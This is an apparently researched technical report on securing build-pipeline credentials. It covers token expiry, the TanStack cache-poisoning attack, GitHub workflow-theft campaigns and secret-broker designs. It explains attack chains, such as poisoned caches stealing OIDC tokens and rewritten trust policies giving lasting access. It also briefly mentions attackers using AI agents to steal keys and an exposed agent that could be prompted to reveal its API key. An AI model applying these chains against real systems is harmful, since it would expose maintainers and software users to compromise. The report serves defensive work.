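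Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, argues that companies should move their build pipelines to SPIFFE as well. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud have no common standard for federation, so a company that uses several must maintain separate trust policies for each, and these tend to drift apart as it grows. With SPIFFE, the identity would be the same everywhere. The paper describes the problem fairly but does not measure how many errors either approach produces. SPIRE is also one more critical system to run. Anyone who takes over its server can issue themselves any identity in the cluster, and two programs the agent can't tell apart get the same identity. A lab with one cloud provider and all its builds on GitHub probably gains little from adding SPIRE to the pipeline, but a lab with its own training clusters has a better case for it.

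### How much expiry helps

Expiry stops a thief only if the credential expires before the thief uses it. A credential with lifetime *L*, stolen at age *a* and used after a delay of *d*, works only if *a* + *d* is less than *L*.

Suppose a job receives a one-hour credential at 12:00 and malware copies it at 12:10. The credential will have expired if the attacker first tries it at 16:40, but if the malware uses it five seconds after the theft, the attacker has nearly 50 minutes left to use it.

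The table gives the chance that a stolen credential still works when the thief first tries it, assuming the theft is equally likely at any moment of the credential's life.

| Lifetime | First use after 10 seconds | After 8 minutes | After 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 47% | 0% |
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 87% | 0% |
| 12 hours | Nearly 100% | 99% | 63% |

The delays of eight minutes and four and a half hours come from incidents in 2026. The longer one is from LiteLLM's October release. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, relays the finding that the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours of the malicious package's first upload. PyPI withdrew the package after about two hours, so the last credentials stolen may have been less than three hours old when the attacker tested them.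 A one-hour credential would still have expired by then.

That attacker may have been faster than the figure suggests. According to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, a Japanese report on an analysis of the malware, the code could check whether the AWS credentials it found were valid. Such a check can run within seconds of the theft. By contrast, *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that in LiteLLM's March incident, Wiz saw attackers validating stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours. The two incidents were measured in different ways and don't establish a trend, but a defender would be unwise to count on a delay of hours.

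Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports an average from the security company Elastic, based on 27 confirmed cases in which malware stole credentials from customers' computers. None of these computers were build runners, and the times may have varied widely. If attackers who steal pipeline credentials work at that speed, credentials that last an hour will stop few of them.

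HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes a case, investigated by the security company Sysdig, in which an intruder found AWS keys in a public storage folder and gained full administrative control in under ten minutes, using AI models for much of the work. The original keys had limited permissions, but they allowed the intruder to alter an existing cloud function, which then created new access keys for a more powerful account. An attacker with a one-hour credential would have had time to do the same, and the new keys would have kept working after it expired. Build roles should therefore have no permission to create users or keys, or to change code that runs with greater permissions than their own.

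Other groups have automated the theft itself. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google saw one criminal group use a set of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in a single campaign lasting less than six hours. That figure doesn't show how soon anyone used each credential, but a system that runs without people could use them at any hour. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google also found an attacker's dashboard that held more than 23,800 secrets and checked them in real time.

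Expiry does more against thieves who want lasting access. Biometric Update also describes the theft of a model provider's API key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The thief used the key for about three weeks, and METR estimated that the model credits were worth about $600,000. If the key had expired after an hour, the thief would have had to return for a new one hundreds of times. Those visits might have worked, because METR had left an agent's dashboard exposed and the agent could be prompted to reveal its key, but each would have given METR another chance to notice the theft.

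Stolen AI keys now have a resale market, which depends on the keys continuing to work. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes services that pool stolen access and sell subscriptions to it, one of them for about $60 a month. A thief supplying that service made over 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. In another campaign, which Amazon disrupted in November, AI agents stole keys for about a month and used them to pay for further thefts, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Credentials that expire within an hour would be of little use to a subscription service, but they would not have prevented a large bill. At the rate of the first theft, one hour of access costs the victim over $100,000.

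The arithmetic also holds only if the attacker steals one credential and leaves. While a job is running, any code in it can request a new OIDC token and exchange it for a new cloud credential. An attacker can therefore keep access for the rest of the job plus the lifetime of the last credential issued. Malware that starts early in a six-hour job with one-hour credentials could have access for nearly seven hours. The TanStack attack in May 2026 exploited a job that could request OIDC tokens.

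### What the change costs

Short-lived credentials make the lab depend on its identity provider. If GitHub's token service fails, no job can deploy, and this may happen when the lab needs to release an urgent fix. The Government Digital Service kept its AWS copies for such a case and gave a major GitHub outage as an example. A lab will probably want an emergency login that works without GitHub, which tends to be a long-lived credential. It belongs outside the pipeline, with an alert on every use.

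Some services accept only static keys, and the teams that use them can't change that. AWS can now act as an identity provider for programs that run on AWS and call outside services, according to Tafani-Dereeper's Datadog newsletter *2025 threat reports, Kubernetes version adoption, and how attackers use AI*. This works only if the outside service accepts AWS's tokens.

In many cases, however, companies use static keys out of habit. Datadog's 2026 survey of companies that use AI models through their cloud provider found that nearly half of those using Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% for Amazon's Bedrock service. Azure creates long-lived keys by default for its AI services, and 97% of organisations left them in place. Datadog advises using the program's own short-lived identity wherever the service supports it.

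Organisations also tend to keep their old keys after the move. On Azure, 52% of the organisations Datadog studied used both keyless logins and long-lived credentials from GitHub Actions, and only 5% had gone fully keyless. The share using both was 22% on AWS and 13% on Google Cloud. These organisations have done most of the work, but a thief can still take the keys they kept, so the migration isn't finished until they have deleted the old keys and nothing has broken.

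Credentials can expire before a long job finishes. AWS's 12-hour maximum is too short for many training runs. At companies that spread their work over several AWS accounts, a job often uses its first role to take on another role in a different account. AWS limits a session obtained this way to one hour, whatever the role's own setting, according to its *API Operations*.

When a job outlasts its credential, the usual answer is to log in again. GitHub will issue a fresh OIDC token as long as the job is running, but some programs read their credentials only once, at the start, and fail when they expire. It is often simpler to log in later. For example, a job that runs tests for three hours and then uploads the results can request its credential just before the upload. Teams under pressure are more likely to raise the role's limit to 12 hours, which is a one-line change. With that limit, a thief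 who waits four and a half hours to use a stolen credential succeeds more often than not.

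## Keep untrusted code out of jobs that can obtain credentials

Short-lived credentials did not protect TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites, when an attacker got hostile code into its release job on 11 May 2026. One of its packages has about 12.7 million downloads a week (NewMaxx, 2026, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*). The project had moved to trusted publishing so there would be no npm token to steal, and every maintainer used two-factor authentication (CybelAngel, *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*). The attacker still published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

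### How the attacker got into TanStack's release job

traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that Tanner Linsley, TanStack's creator, published on the day of the attack. On 10 May the attacker made a fork of the project's repository and gave it an unrelated name, which made it harder to find in a search of forks. The malicious commit named its author as "claude", after Anthropic's AI model, which had nothing to do with it. At 10:49 UTC the next morning the attacker opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project.

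TanStack ran several workflows on each pull request. GitHub held back the main one because a maintainer must approve a newcomer's code before it runs, and none did. Two others started immediately because they used a trigger called `pull_request_target`, which skips that approval. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) explains that GitHub added the trigger in 2020 because a workflow that starts from a fork normally gets a read-only job token and no secrets, so it can't label or comment on the pull request. The trigger runs the project's own copy of the workflow with a token that can write and with access to secrets.

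This is safe as long as the workflow only handles labels and comments. One of TanStack's two workflows downloaded and built contributors' code to measure how much a change would add to the size of the finished library, and at 11:11 it built the attacker's code.

The workflow's author had seen the danger and put the build in its own job with read-only permissions. That kept the attacker's code from changing the repository, but the code could still write to the cache, because GitHub's caching step uses a separate internal credential that the permission settings don't affect. Runs started by `pull_request_target` also share their cache with runs on the main branch. The attacker's code altered the package manager's download folder, and the job saved the 1.1-gigabyte folder under the name the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and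 deleted the branch.

Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's files during the build. It had permission to request OIDC tokens for trusted publishing, so the malware took a token from the runner's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. The tests failed and the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the first malicious versions had reached npm by 19:20:39. A second merge had already started another run with the same cache, and that run published a second malicious version of each package at 19:26:14.

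An outside researcher raised the alarm at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases. npm doesn't let owners withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so for nearly all the affected packages, TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm to remove them. This left those versions available for hours longer.

During that time the malware collected credentials from machines that installed the packages and used them to infect other packages the credentials' owners maintained. By the next day it had spread to at least 169 packages, including Mistral's. It also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the attackers got no further than its GitHub environment.

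### Why the attack needed all three flaws

The postmortem says that each of the three flaws was necessary and none was enough alone. If the size-measuring workflow had not built outside code, the attacker could not have written to the cache, since GitHub was holding back the ordinary workflow. If the release job had not restored that cache, the attacker's code would have stayed in a job that couldn't publish anything. If the build had run without permission to request OIDC tokens, the malware would have reached the release workflow but been unable to upload anything. It could still have altered the files awaiting release, but the failed tests would have blocked their release.

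When Linsley published, TanStack had not yet confirmed from its logs that the size-measuring job had used GitHub's standard caching step. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an advisory last updated in June, gives the same three-part explanation.

None of the techniques was new. GitHub's security researchers described the danger of building outside code under `pull_request_target` in 2021, and the researcher Adnan Khan showed in 2024 that a job with a read-only token could poison a cache and attack a release through it. Houwing describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. The attackers hid code in a branch name to get it into a build, then poisoned the cache, and the project's release workflow built two infected versions from it. They uploaded two more with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. TanStack's attacker copied the memory-reading script, including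 its credit line, from a March 2025 attack.

Two months before the TanStack attack, a post on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2026) advised maintainers to scan their workflows for unsafe patterns, but TanStack had not audited its own.

Expiry didn't help because the poisoned cache sat for more than seven hours before any credential existed. Once the release job started, the malware could obtain a token and use it in the same run, and the first packages reached npm eight seconds before that run ended. The delay *d* in the earlier formula was therefore close to zero. A token lifetime short enough to stop the malware would also have stopped the legitimate release.

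### What a provenance attestation can show

The malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations, which correctly recorded that TanStack's release workflow had produced them from the main branch of TanStack's repository. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) observes that npm treated them as legitimate, signed releases. According to the blog saltdata, the attestation identified the workflow but did not prove that the intended publishing step had released the package. A customer who checked the signature, repository and workflow would have found nothing wrong.

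Later in May, a campaign called Megalodon pushed malicious commits to more than 5,500 repositories, including that of the chat platform Tiledesk. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* reports the security company SafeDep's finding that a Tiledesk maintainer then unknowingly published several infected versions. The attacker never accessed the npm account. An accurate attestation for those versions would have pointed to the project's real repository, which contained the malicious code.

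An attestation is still useful against a thief who uploads a package from outside the project's pipeline with a stolen token. If a package normally has an attestation from that pipeline and a new version arrives without one, a customer has good reason to hold off on installing it.

### Controls, and what each would have stopped

The table applies the usual defences to the TanStack attack.

| Control | Effect on the TanStack attack | Main cost |
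|---|---|---|
| Never build outside code under a privileged trigger | Keeps the attacker's code from running | Comments on outside contributions need a second workflow |
| No shared caches in release jobs | Keeps the code out of the release | Slower releases |
| Separate publish job, with the only permission to request OIDC tokens | Prevents the direct uploads | More configuration, and files to pass between jobs |
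| Human approval of each release | May prevent the uploads, if the reviewer notices | A person must be available |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Blocks the theft of victims' secrets but not the uploads | Builds break when a needed address is missing |
| Pinned versions | Protects customers who had pinned earlier versions | Updates need deliberate work |
| Release-age delay | Protects customers | Fixes arrive late |
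| Disabled install scripts | Protects customers | Some packages need exceptions |

Many of these require the team to make a deliberate change. Houwing notes that GitHub made the job token read-only by default in 2023 only for new organisations and repositories, and that many of the past year's protections are also optional for existing ones. GitHub explains that security changes can break existing workflows or force people to alter them.

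A project that wants to measure outside contributions can split the work between two workflows. The first builds the code under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, without secrets, and saves the result as a file. The second has permission to comment, and only reads the file and posts the result. It must treat the file's contents as hostile, since an attacker took control of an Ultralytics build through a branch name. VPN Central's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials* reports that TanStack took the simpler course of removing `pull_request_target` from its build workflows. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack also considered restricting outside pull requests altogether, which is a serious drawback for a project that depends on contributors.

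Releasing without a cache would slow TanStack down only a little. Its 1.1 gigabytes would take about a minute and a half to download at 100 megabits per second, a slow connection for a data centre. Large projects that also cache compiled code would lose more time. Test jobs can keep their caches, provided the release job never reads from them.

GitHub grants permission to request OIDC tokens to a whole job, so if one job both tests and publishes a package, the test libraries have that permission too. A split workflow avoids this by building and testing the package in one job without the permission, then passing the finished file to a second job that only uploads it. hari7261, in *TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)*, recommends granting the permission only to the upload job and keeping caches and untrusted files out of it. The upload job should also not install the project's dependencies,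 since any of them could contain the next attack. On a company's own runners, the two jobs need separate machines, or malware left by the build may still be there when the upload starts.

A separate publish job will still upload whatever the build job gives it, so malware that alters the finished package without breaking the tests would be published under the project's name. The postmortem says TanStack was lucky that the attacker's code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Job separation therefore also needs the cache rule. With both in place, an attacker would have to get code into the repository or a dependency.

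Pinning an action to an exact commit removes the floating tag that was a weakness in OpenAI's signing workflow. TanStack also used floating labels for some actions, and although they played no part in this attack, TanStack has since pinned every action. The pinned commit needs checking too, because GitHub serves commits from a fork as though they belonged to the original repository. The security company Chainguard demonstrated this problem in 2023, and the malicious TanStack packages relied on it to fetch code from the attacker's fork at an address under TanStack's own name.

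Waiting a day before installing new releases would have kept out the TanStack packages if npm removed them within hours, as it did with Axios. A day would have been too short for Tiledesk, since the first infected version appeared on 19 May and the attack was still producing new ones on 21 May. A week is safer, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The delay works only if someone examines new versions in the meantime, but security companies scan public registries continually, so it still offers some protection if everyone waits.

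Disabling install scripts would have stopped the TanStack malware on customers' machines, where it ran during installation, but it would not have protected TanStack, whose workflow ran the attacker's code as part of an ordinary build.

Outbound limits also don't fully protect publishing, because a release job has to reach npm, and TanStack's malware uploaded its packages straight there. The limits would have helped more on customers' build machines, where the malware sent stolen credentials through an encrypted messenger's file servers, which a build has no reason to contact. A list of permitted addresses is much stronger than a list of blocked ones. StepSecurity's analysis *WFX Phantom* found that the attacker in a November 2026 campaign switched from dedicated servers to the messaging service Telegram within two days, which made the published list of addresses to block useless. StepSecurity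 sells security tools for build pipelines. GitHub's own firewall only logs traffic so far, so a team that wants to block traffic now needs another product or its own runners.

### How well approval gates hold

The most detailed data on approval gates comes from GhostAction, a series of attacks named by GitGuardian. The attackers use stolen GitHub credentials to add or alter a workflow so that it sends the repository's secrets to a server they control. GitGuardian reported that in September 2025 the attackers took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories.

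On 28 July 2026 GitHub began holding potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. GitGuardian examined 3,669 workflow runs from the GhostAction wave of August and September 2026 and found that 499 (about 14%) had executed. It confirmed the theft of 26 of the 2,577 targeted secrets (1%). ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, a Colombian news report, says that GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the runs and that the 26 secrets came from 13 repositories.

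The 1% is probably too low. If the targeted secrets were spread evenly over the runs, the 499 that executed would have had access to about 350 secrets. Some of those runs may have failed to send any out, but some thefts may have left no proof. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the two waves hit different repositories. Even so, a fall from thousands of stolen secrets to a few dozen is hard to explain without the gate.

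The gate was less effective in October. A new wave, strongest on 8 and 9 October, put malicious workflows in more than 30,000 repositories and tried to steal 3,174 secrets. GitHub started blocking these workflows on 9 October, but some had already run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. Nobody knows how many secrets the attackers got. GitGuardian found that further waves on 10 and 12 October stole nothing. GitHub decides which runs look malicious, so a new variant may get through until GitHub learns to recognise it.

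Private repositories don't have this protection. From September, Wiz tracked a similar campaign, Gheist, which had used over 850 compromised accounts to plant more than 13,500 branches. Every run Wiz examined in a public repository was still waiting for approval, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports. In private repositories, the workflows ran and printed re-encoded secrets into the job's log. The attacker downloaded the log through GitHub, so there was no suspicious address for an outbound limit to block.

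Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that workflows on the attacker's branches assumed the victims' AWS roles. A trust policy limited to the main branch would have refused them. The main lesson for an AI lab, whose most valuable code is private, is to set up its own approval step using a protected environment with a required reviewer. Every job that names the environment then waits for approval, whether or not GitHub finds the job suspicious.

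Approval works best when the reviewer sees what is about to be published. TanStack's trusted publishing had no review of each upload, so merging a change was enough to start a release. The malware was in the cache, so a reviewer who looked only at the merged code would have seen a harmless fix. Seeing 42 packages waiting for release after a small fix might have led a reviewer to ask why. GitHub has planned staged publishing for npm, which devtake describes as a review period before release.

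An attacker with stolen credentials must also be unable to approve a release. In LiteLLM's October breach, the attacker approved the malicious release with a second developer's stolen token. Requiring a phishing-resistant login for each approval, such as a touch on a hardware key, would make that harder. Approvals cause delays, and a reviewer who approves twenty routine releases a week may get bored and stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to require approval for publishing, signing and access to model weights, but to let ordinary tests run without it.

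Old malicious workflows also need to be removed. ENTER.CO reported that only 124 of the 772 repositories affected in the late-summer wave had been cleaned up by 5 October, and that in 92 cases the attackers had reused a workflow left over from an earlier attack.

### When a short-lived credential creates a lasting one

From 10 to 12 November 2026 an attacker put a script that steals secrets into 8,093 public repositories, according to a count by the security company SafeDep reported in *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The count covers only main branches, so the true number may be higher. Aikido, another security company, confirmed that the script ran in at least 1,806 repositories, and Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later put that figure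 at about 1,970. These are also minimum figures, because the attacker usually reversed the change within minutes and deleted the logs.

The attacker used valid tokens for more than 4,800 accounts, not a flaw in GitHub, and tested each with a harmless-looking pull request before adding the script. Most changes were to existing workflows, but in 771 cases the script went into the project's install step, where it could also run on a developer's own computer. npm's new default restricts the install scripts of dependencies, so it may not stop a script in the project itself. The targets included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*, also on iXBT.

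The script didn't stop at copying secrets. If the job could request an OIDC token, the script exchanged it for a session on AWS, Azure or Google Cloud and tried to turn that session into permanent access. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes three ways it did this:

- It created long-lived AWS access keys.
- It rewrote the trust policy of an AWS role to accept any AWS account.
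- It added a new trusted identity to Azure applications, so that workflows in the compromised repository could keep signing in.

Suppose a job receives a one-hour AWS credential at 14:00, and at 14:01 an untrusted script in the job uses it to change the role's trust policy so that an attacker's outside AWS account can assume the role. The credential expires at 15:00, but the attacker can keep assuming the role and getting new one-hour credentials until somebody repairs the policy. Replacing every secret in the pipeline would not end this access, because the attacker no longer needs any of them.

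This works only if the role can create keys or change trust policies, and most build jobs need neither power. Some deployment jobs need them because teams often create cloud roles with the same tools that deploy their software. Those jobs should be separate, run rarely and require approval. In AWS, an organisation can also set a rule that denies these actions to every other build role, even if the role's own permissions allow them. Teams then have less freedom to set up their own infrastructure, and a central group has to handle the exceptions. The public counts cover runs of the script, so they don't show how many cloud accounts it changed.

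The campaign also got past some of the controls described above. The attacker pushed to main branches, so a trust policy limited to the main branch would have admitted the script. The script could forge the results of automated checks that some repositories require before accepting a change. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the main branch, with no exemption for administrators or bots, would have been a better barrier.

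### Does trusted publishing only move the problem?

The TanStack attack is a good argument for scepticism about trusted publishing, which removed the stored token but let any code running in the release job publish. As the postmortem points out, once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code in the workflow can obtain the right to publish. The malware was then published with an attestation that made it look more trustworthy. LiteLLM's October breach followed the same pattern.

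But trusted publishing also removes a good deal of risk. During the first GhostAction campaign, PyPI (2025) found that many of the targeted repositories stored PyPI tokens as GitHub secrets and that attackers had stolen some of them. PyPI saw no sign that anyone had used the stolen tokens, but it had to cancel the affected ones and contact the maintainers. A project that used trusted publishing and kept no old tokens would have had no stored PyPI token for attackers to steal.

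Trusted publishing also limited the damage at TanStack. The malware could publish only the 42 of TanStack's 295 packages that trusted one release workflow, while a maintainer's npm token might have covered them all. It also lost the ability to publish when the job ended. To publish again, it would have needed another release run with the poisoned cache, and TanStack deleted its caches that evening. With a stored npm token, the attacker could have kept publishing from anywhere for up to 90 days, unless somebody noticed and revoked it.

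Trusted publishing moves the problem to a place where the team has more control over it. A stored token can leak from a laptop, a log or a vendor's system, and the thief can then use it without touching the project again. With trusted publishing, an attacker has to get code into a particular workflow, or gain the power to change it, which gives the team more chances to block or notice the attempt. The team loses much of this benefit if it leaves its tests and caches in the publishing job.

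Trusted publishing also doesn't by itself stop maintainers from publishing through their own accounts. TanStack had seven people with that right on npm, and an attacker who stole any one maintainer's credentials could have done the same damage without exploiting a cache or a workflow. devtake reports that the project is reducing the number.

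## Issue the remaining secrets on demand through a broker

Some services can't check a build job's identity, so a job that uses them needs a secret. A database may accept only usernames and passwords, and a Mac will trust only an app signed with a particular private key. A secret broker checks the job's OIDC token on the service's behalf. It keeps the long-lived secret and either issues the job a narrow credential that expires or does the task that needs the secret, such as signing the app.

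Brokers come in four main designs, and the choice depends largely on what the service supports. A broker can create temporary accounts only if the service lets an administrator create accounts, but a proxy that adds a password to web requests works with almost any web service.

### A vault that creates an account for each request

HashiCorp Vault can create a new database account every time a job asks for one. The sequence below follows HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management*, with the login that GitHub recommends for build jobs:

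1. The job sends its OIDC token to Vault, which checks it against a trust policy and returns a temporary Vault login.
2. The job asks for an account under a named role, such as "read-only".
3. Vault logs in to the database with its own administrator account and creates a user with a random password and the role's permissions.
4. Vault gives the job the username and password, along with a lease, which sets how long the account may exist.
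5. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the account. The job can also renew the lease, up to a fixed maximum, or end it early.

In HashiCorp's example, a lease lasts an hour and can be renewed for up to 24 hours in total. Vault can lease access to cloud accounts in the same way. Each job gets its own username, so an investigator can trace a suspicious query in the database's log to one job, as HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* points out.

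The job still receives a working password, which malicious code can send elsewhere, so the length of the lease matters. HashiCorp suggests starting with a generous 24 to 48 hours and then adjusting, though it also says that short-lived programs should have short leases and that a pipeline's lease must outlast its longest run. A team that never adjusts gains little, because by the earlier formula a 24-hour credential would still work 81% of the time for a thief who waits four and a half hours. An hour is enough for a 20-minute release job.

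Vault can also fail to delete an account. If a team doesn't specify how to remove accounts, Vault uses generic commands, and HashiCorp's *Vault Database Secret Engine Leaving Expired Credentials Utilizing a Custom revocation statement* describes databases that filled up with old users. HashiCorp's sample role for PostgreSQL, a common database, also sets the expiry time in the database, so the password stops working even if the account remains. It's worth ending a lease by hand once to check that the database refuses the login.

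Creating and deleting users slows down some busy databases. For these, Vault can keep one account and change its password on a schedule, such as daily. Every job that asks then gets the same password until the next change, and the database's log no longer shows which job did what.

### A token broker for repositories

The job token can't change any repository other than the job's own. For jobs that need to, GitHub suggests installing a GitHub App and storing its credentials where the workflow can use them. Any code in the job can then reach the App's private key. A token broker avoids this by holding the key itself.

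Chainguard's *Octo STS Overview* describes an open-source broker of this kind:

1. An administrator installs the broker's GitHub App and writes policy files that specify which identities may do what in which repositories.
2. The job sends the broker its OIDC token.
3. The broker compares the token with the policy and, if they match, uses the App's key to request a token from GitHub with only the permissions that the policy lists.
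4. The job receives that token, which expires after an hour.

Whoever can edit the policy file decides who gets access. The online marketplace Etsy publishes a similar broker, *github-app-sts*, which can load the policy either from the target repository or from one designated repository for the whole organisation. Keeping the policy in the target repository is convenient for teams, but anyone who can change that repository's code can probably widen access to it as well. A designated repository lets a security team review each change, but teams have to wait for the review.

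A stricter design gives the job no choice over its access. The *Security model* for github-token-broker, one developer's project, describes a broker whose administrator fixes the repository and permissions at installation, so a caller can't ask for more. Each installation serves one repository, which suits a few sensitive jobs better than a company with a thousand projects.

Brokered tokens can also be more powerful than the job token they replace. Chainguard notes that Octo STS tokens can change workflow files, which the job token can't do. Tools that update dependencies can use this permission, but so could someone who stole the token, and they could then get at the repository's stored secrets. Very few policies should allow it.

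### Grafana Labs' broker

After the TanStack malware ran on its runners, Grafana Labs required repositories to use a token broker before normal work on them could resume. The attacker had copied Grafana's repositories with a credential that the company missed when it replaced the others. On 18 May 2026, Grafana froze all non-critical code and deployment changes. According to Grafana Labs, from 26 May it lifted the freeze only for repositories that staff had fully reviewed and moved to a broker that issues short-lived, narrowly limited GitHub App tokens.

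Grafana Labs audited 280 of its GitHub Apps during the response, cutting permissions and removing several. StepSecurity (2025) described the workflow that probably leaked the first credential in an earlier attack, in April 2025. It ran on `pull_request_target` and created a GitHub App token inside the job, which requires the App's private key. After that attack, the company reported that it had introduced separate vaults and short-lived tokens. In 2026, the attacker made the first malicious commit some 60 hours after the malware first ran, so these measures evidently didn't cover everything. A one-hour token would have expired by then, though a faster attacker could still have used it.

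The freeze also addressed the problem of unfinished migrations, which Datadog found to be common on Azure. Grafana's engineers couldn't ship ordinary changes until their repository had moved. This is a disruptive way to finish a migration, and few companies would accept it unless an incident forced them to.

Grafana promised technical details "in the coming weeks" in its June review, but doesn't seem to have published them by early December. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Grafana built the broker or adopted an existing one, how it identifies callers, or who can change its policies.

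### A signing service

A signing service keeps the private key and returns only signatures. The job never needs the signing key that OpenAI had to replace after the Axios attack. The usual sequence is:

1. The job builds the program and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The job sends the hash and its OIDC token to the signing service.
3. The service checks the identity against its policy and may wait for a person to approve the request.
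4. The service signs the hash, usually inside a hardware security module, a device built so that keys can't be copied out of it, and logs the request.
5. The job attaches the signature to the program.

Many companies need something like this for Windows anyway, because industry rules have required hardware storage for the keys behind publicly trusted code-signing certificates since June 2023. Mac apps take more work because Apple's standard signing tool looks for the key in the Mac's keychain. The team needs either an extension that passes requests on to the service or different signing software.

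The signing service receives only a hash, so it can't check what the file does. Malicious code in the job can submit the hash of its own program and get back a genuine signature. In a stronger design, the service fetches the finished file from the build system and signs it only after checking that the expected workflow produced it. Comparing the signing log with the list of planned releases would also expose an extra signature, though perhaps not before someone had used it.

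If OpenAI's job had used a signing service, malware in the job could not have copied the key. OpenAI would still have had to search the service's log for signatures it didn't recognise. If it found none, it could have kept the certificate and spared its customers four app updates.

### A proxy that adds the credential

With a proxy, the job sends a request without the real credential, and a separate program outside the job adds it on the way out:

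1. The job sends its request to the proxy, with no key or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The proxy checks that the destination, and ideally the type of request, is on a permitted list.
3. The proxy adds the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the job.

The proxy has to read the job's traffic to change it, so the job must trust the proxy's certificate for encrypted connections. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a version released in April for code running in isolated environments, or sandboxes. Most such products target AI agents, but the method also suits build jobs.

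A proxy can hide a key from untrusted code, but the code can still use the service. In *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar*, an example from the cloud company Modal, the code finds no key in its environment, and its direct connection to the service fails. When it calls the service through the proxy with an invalid key, it gets a normal reply. Modal points out that the code can make unlimited calls this way and suggests limiting the rate of calls in the proxy.

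The proxy must run where the job can't reach its memory or files. On GitHub-hosted runners, any step can gain administrator rights, so a proxy on the same runner protects very little.

A key can also leak through the service that receives it. E2B, which sells sandboxes, tells customers to choose trusted hosts because those hosts receive the credential. Some services repeat a key in an error message, so a proxy from the access-control company Permit.io removes the secret from replies, according to the company's guide *Credentials & Connections*. But a filter that looks for the stored key won't catch a new one. Many container registries answer a login with a temporary token, and the job ends up holding that token unless the proxy handles the exchange itself.

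### What malicious code in the job can still do

The table assumes that malicious code is already running in a job that the broker accepts.

| Design | What the code can copy | What it can do during the job | What lasts after the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | A database or cloud account | Anything the account allows | The account, until its lease ends |
| Token broker | A repository token | Anything the policy allows in the named repositories | The token, for up to an hour |
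| Signing service | No signing key | Request signatures, including for its own files | Signatures already made |
| Proxy | Usually nothing | Send any request the proxy permits | Changes already made |

With a vault or token broker, an attacker can steal the credential and use it from another machine if the service accepts connections from there. The other two designs force the attacker to work through the broker, where the team can refuse, slow down or record each request. They are better for secrets whose misuse is hard to reverse, especially signing keys.

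None of the four designs can distinguish a legitimate request from a malicious one in the same job, so malicious code in that job can ask the broker for any secret the job is allowed to have.

### One release job, before and after

Suppose a lab's release job signs a command-line coding tool, uploads it to a registry that accepts only a username and password, and adds the new version to a database that installed copies check for updates. The job also runs the tests and takes 20 minutes.

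Before brokering, the registry login, database password and signing key are all in GitHub's encrypted store, and the workflow names each one. A malicious test library that runs five minutes into the job can copy them within a second. The login and password work until someone changes them, and the signing key works until its certificate expires. The lab then has to replace all three and ship a newly signed tool to every customer.

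For the new version, the lab first splits the job in two, applying a lesson from the attack on TanStack. The build job holds no secrets. A separate release job, which installs no dependencies, uses a protected environment called "release", and all three brokers accept requests only from that environment.

| Time | What happens | What the release job holds |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The build job starts, tests the tool and saves the finished file | Not yet started |
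| 14:15 | The release job starts and fetches the file | Its GitHub identity |
| 14:16 | The signing service signs the file's hash | A signature |
| 14:17 | The job uploads through a proxy that permits only this package | Nothing new |
| 14:18 | Vault creates an account that can only add rows to the version table, with a ten-minute lease | A database password |
| 14:19 | The job adds the new version and ends the lease | Nothing that works |

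A malicious library running in the build job at 14:05 now finds no secrets to copy, and the brokers reject its requests because the build job doesn't name the "release" environment. The library can still alter the finished file, which the release job would then sign and publish.

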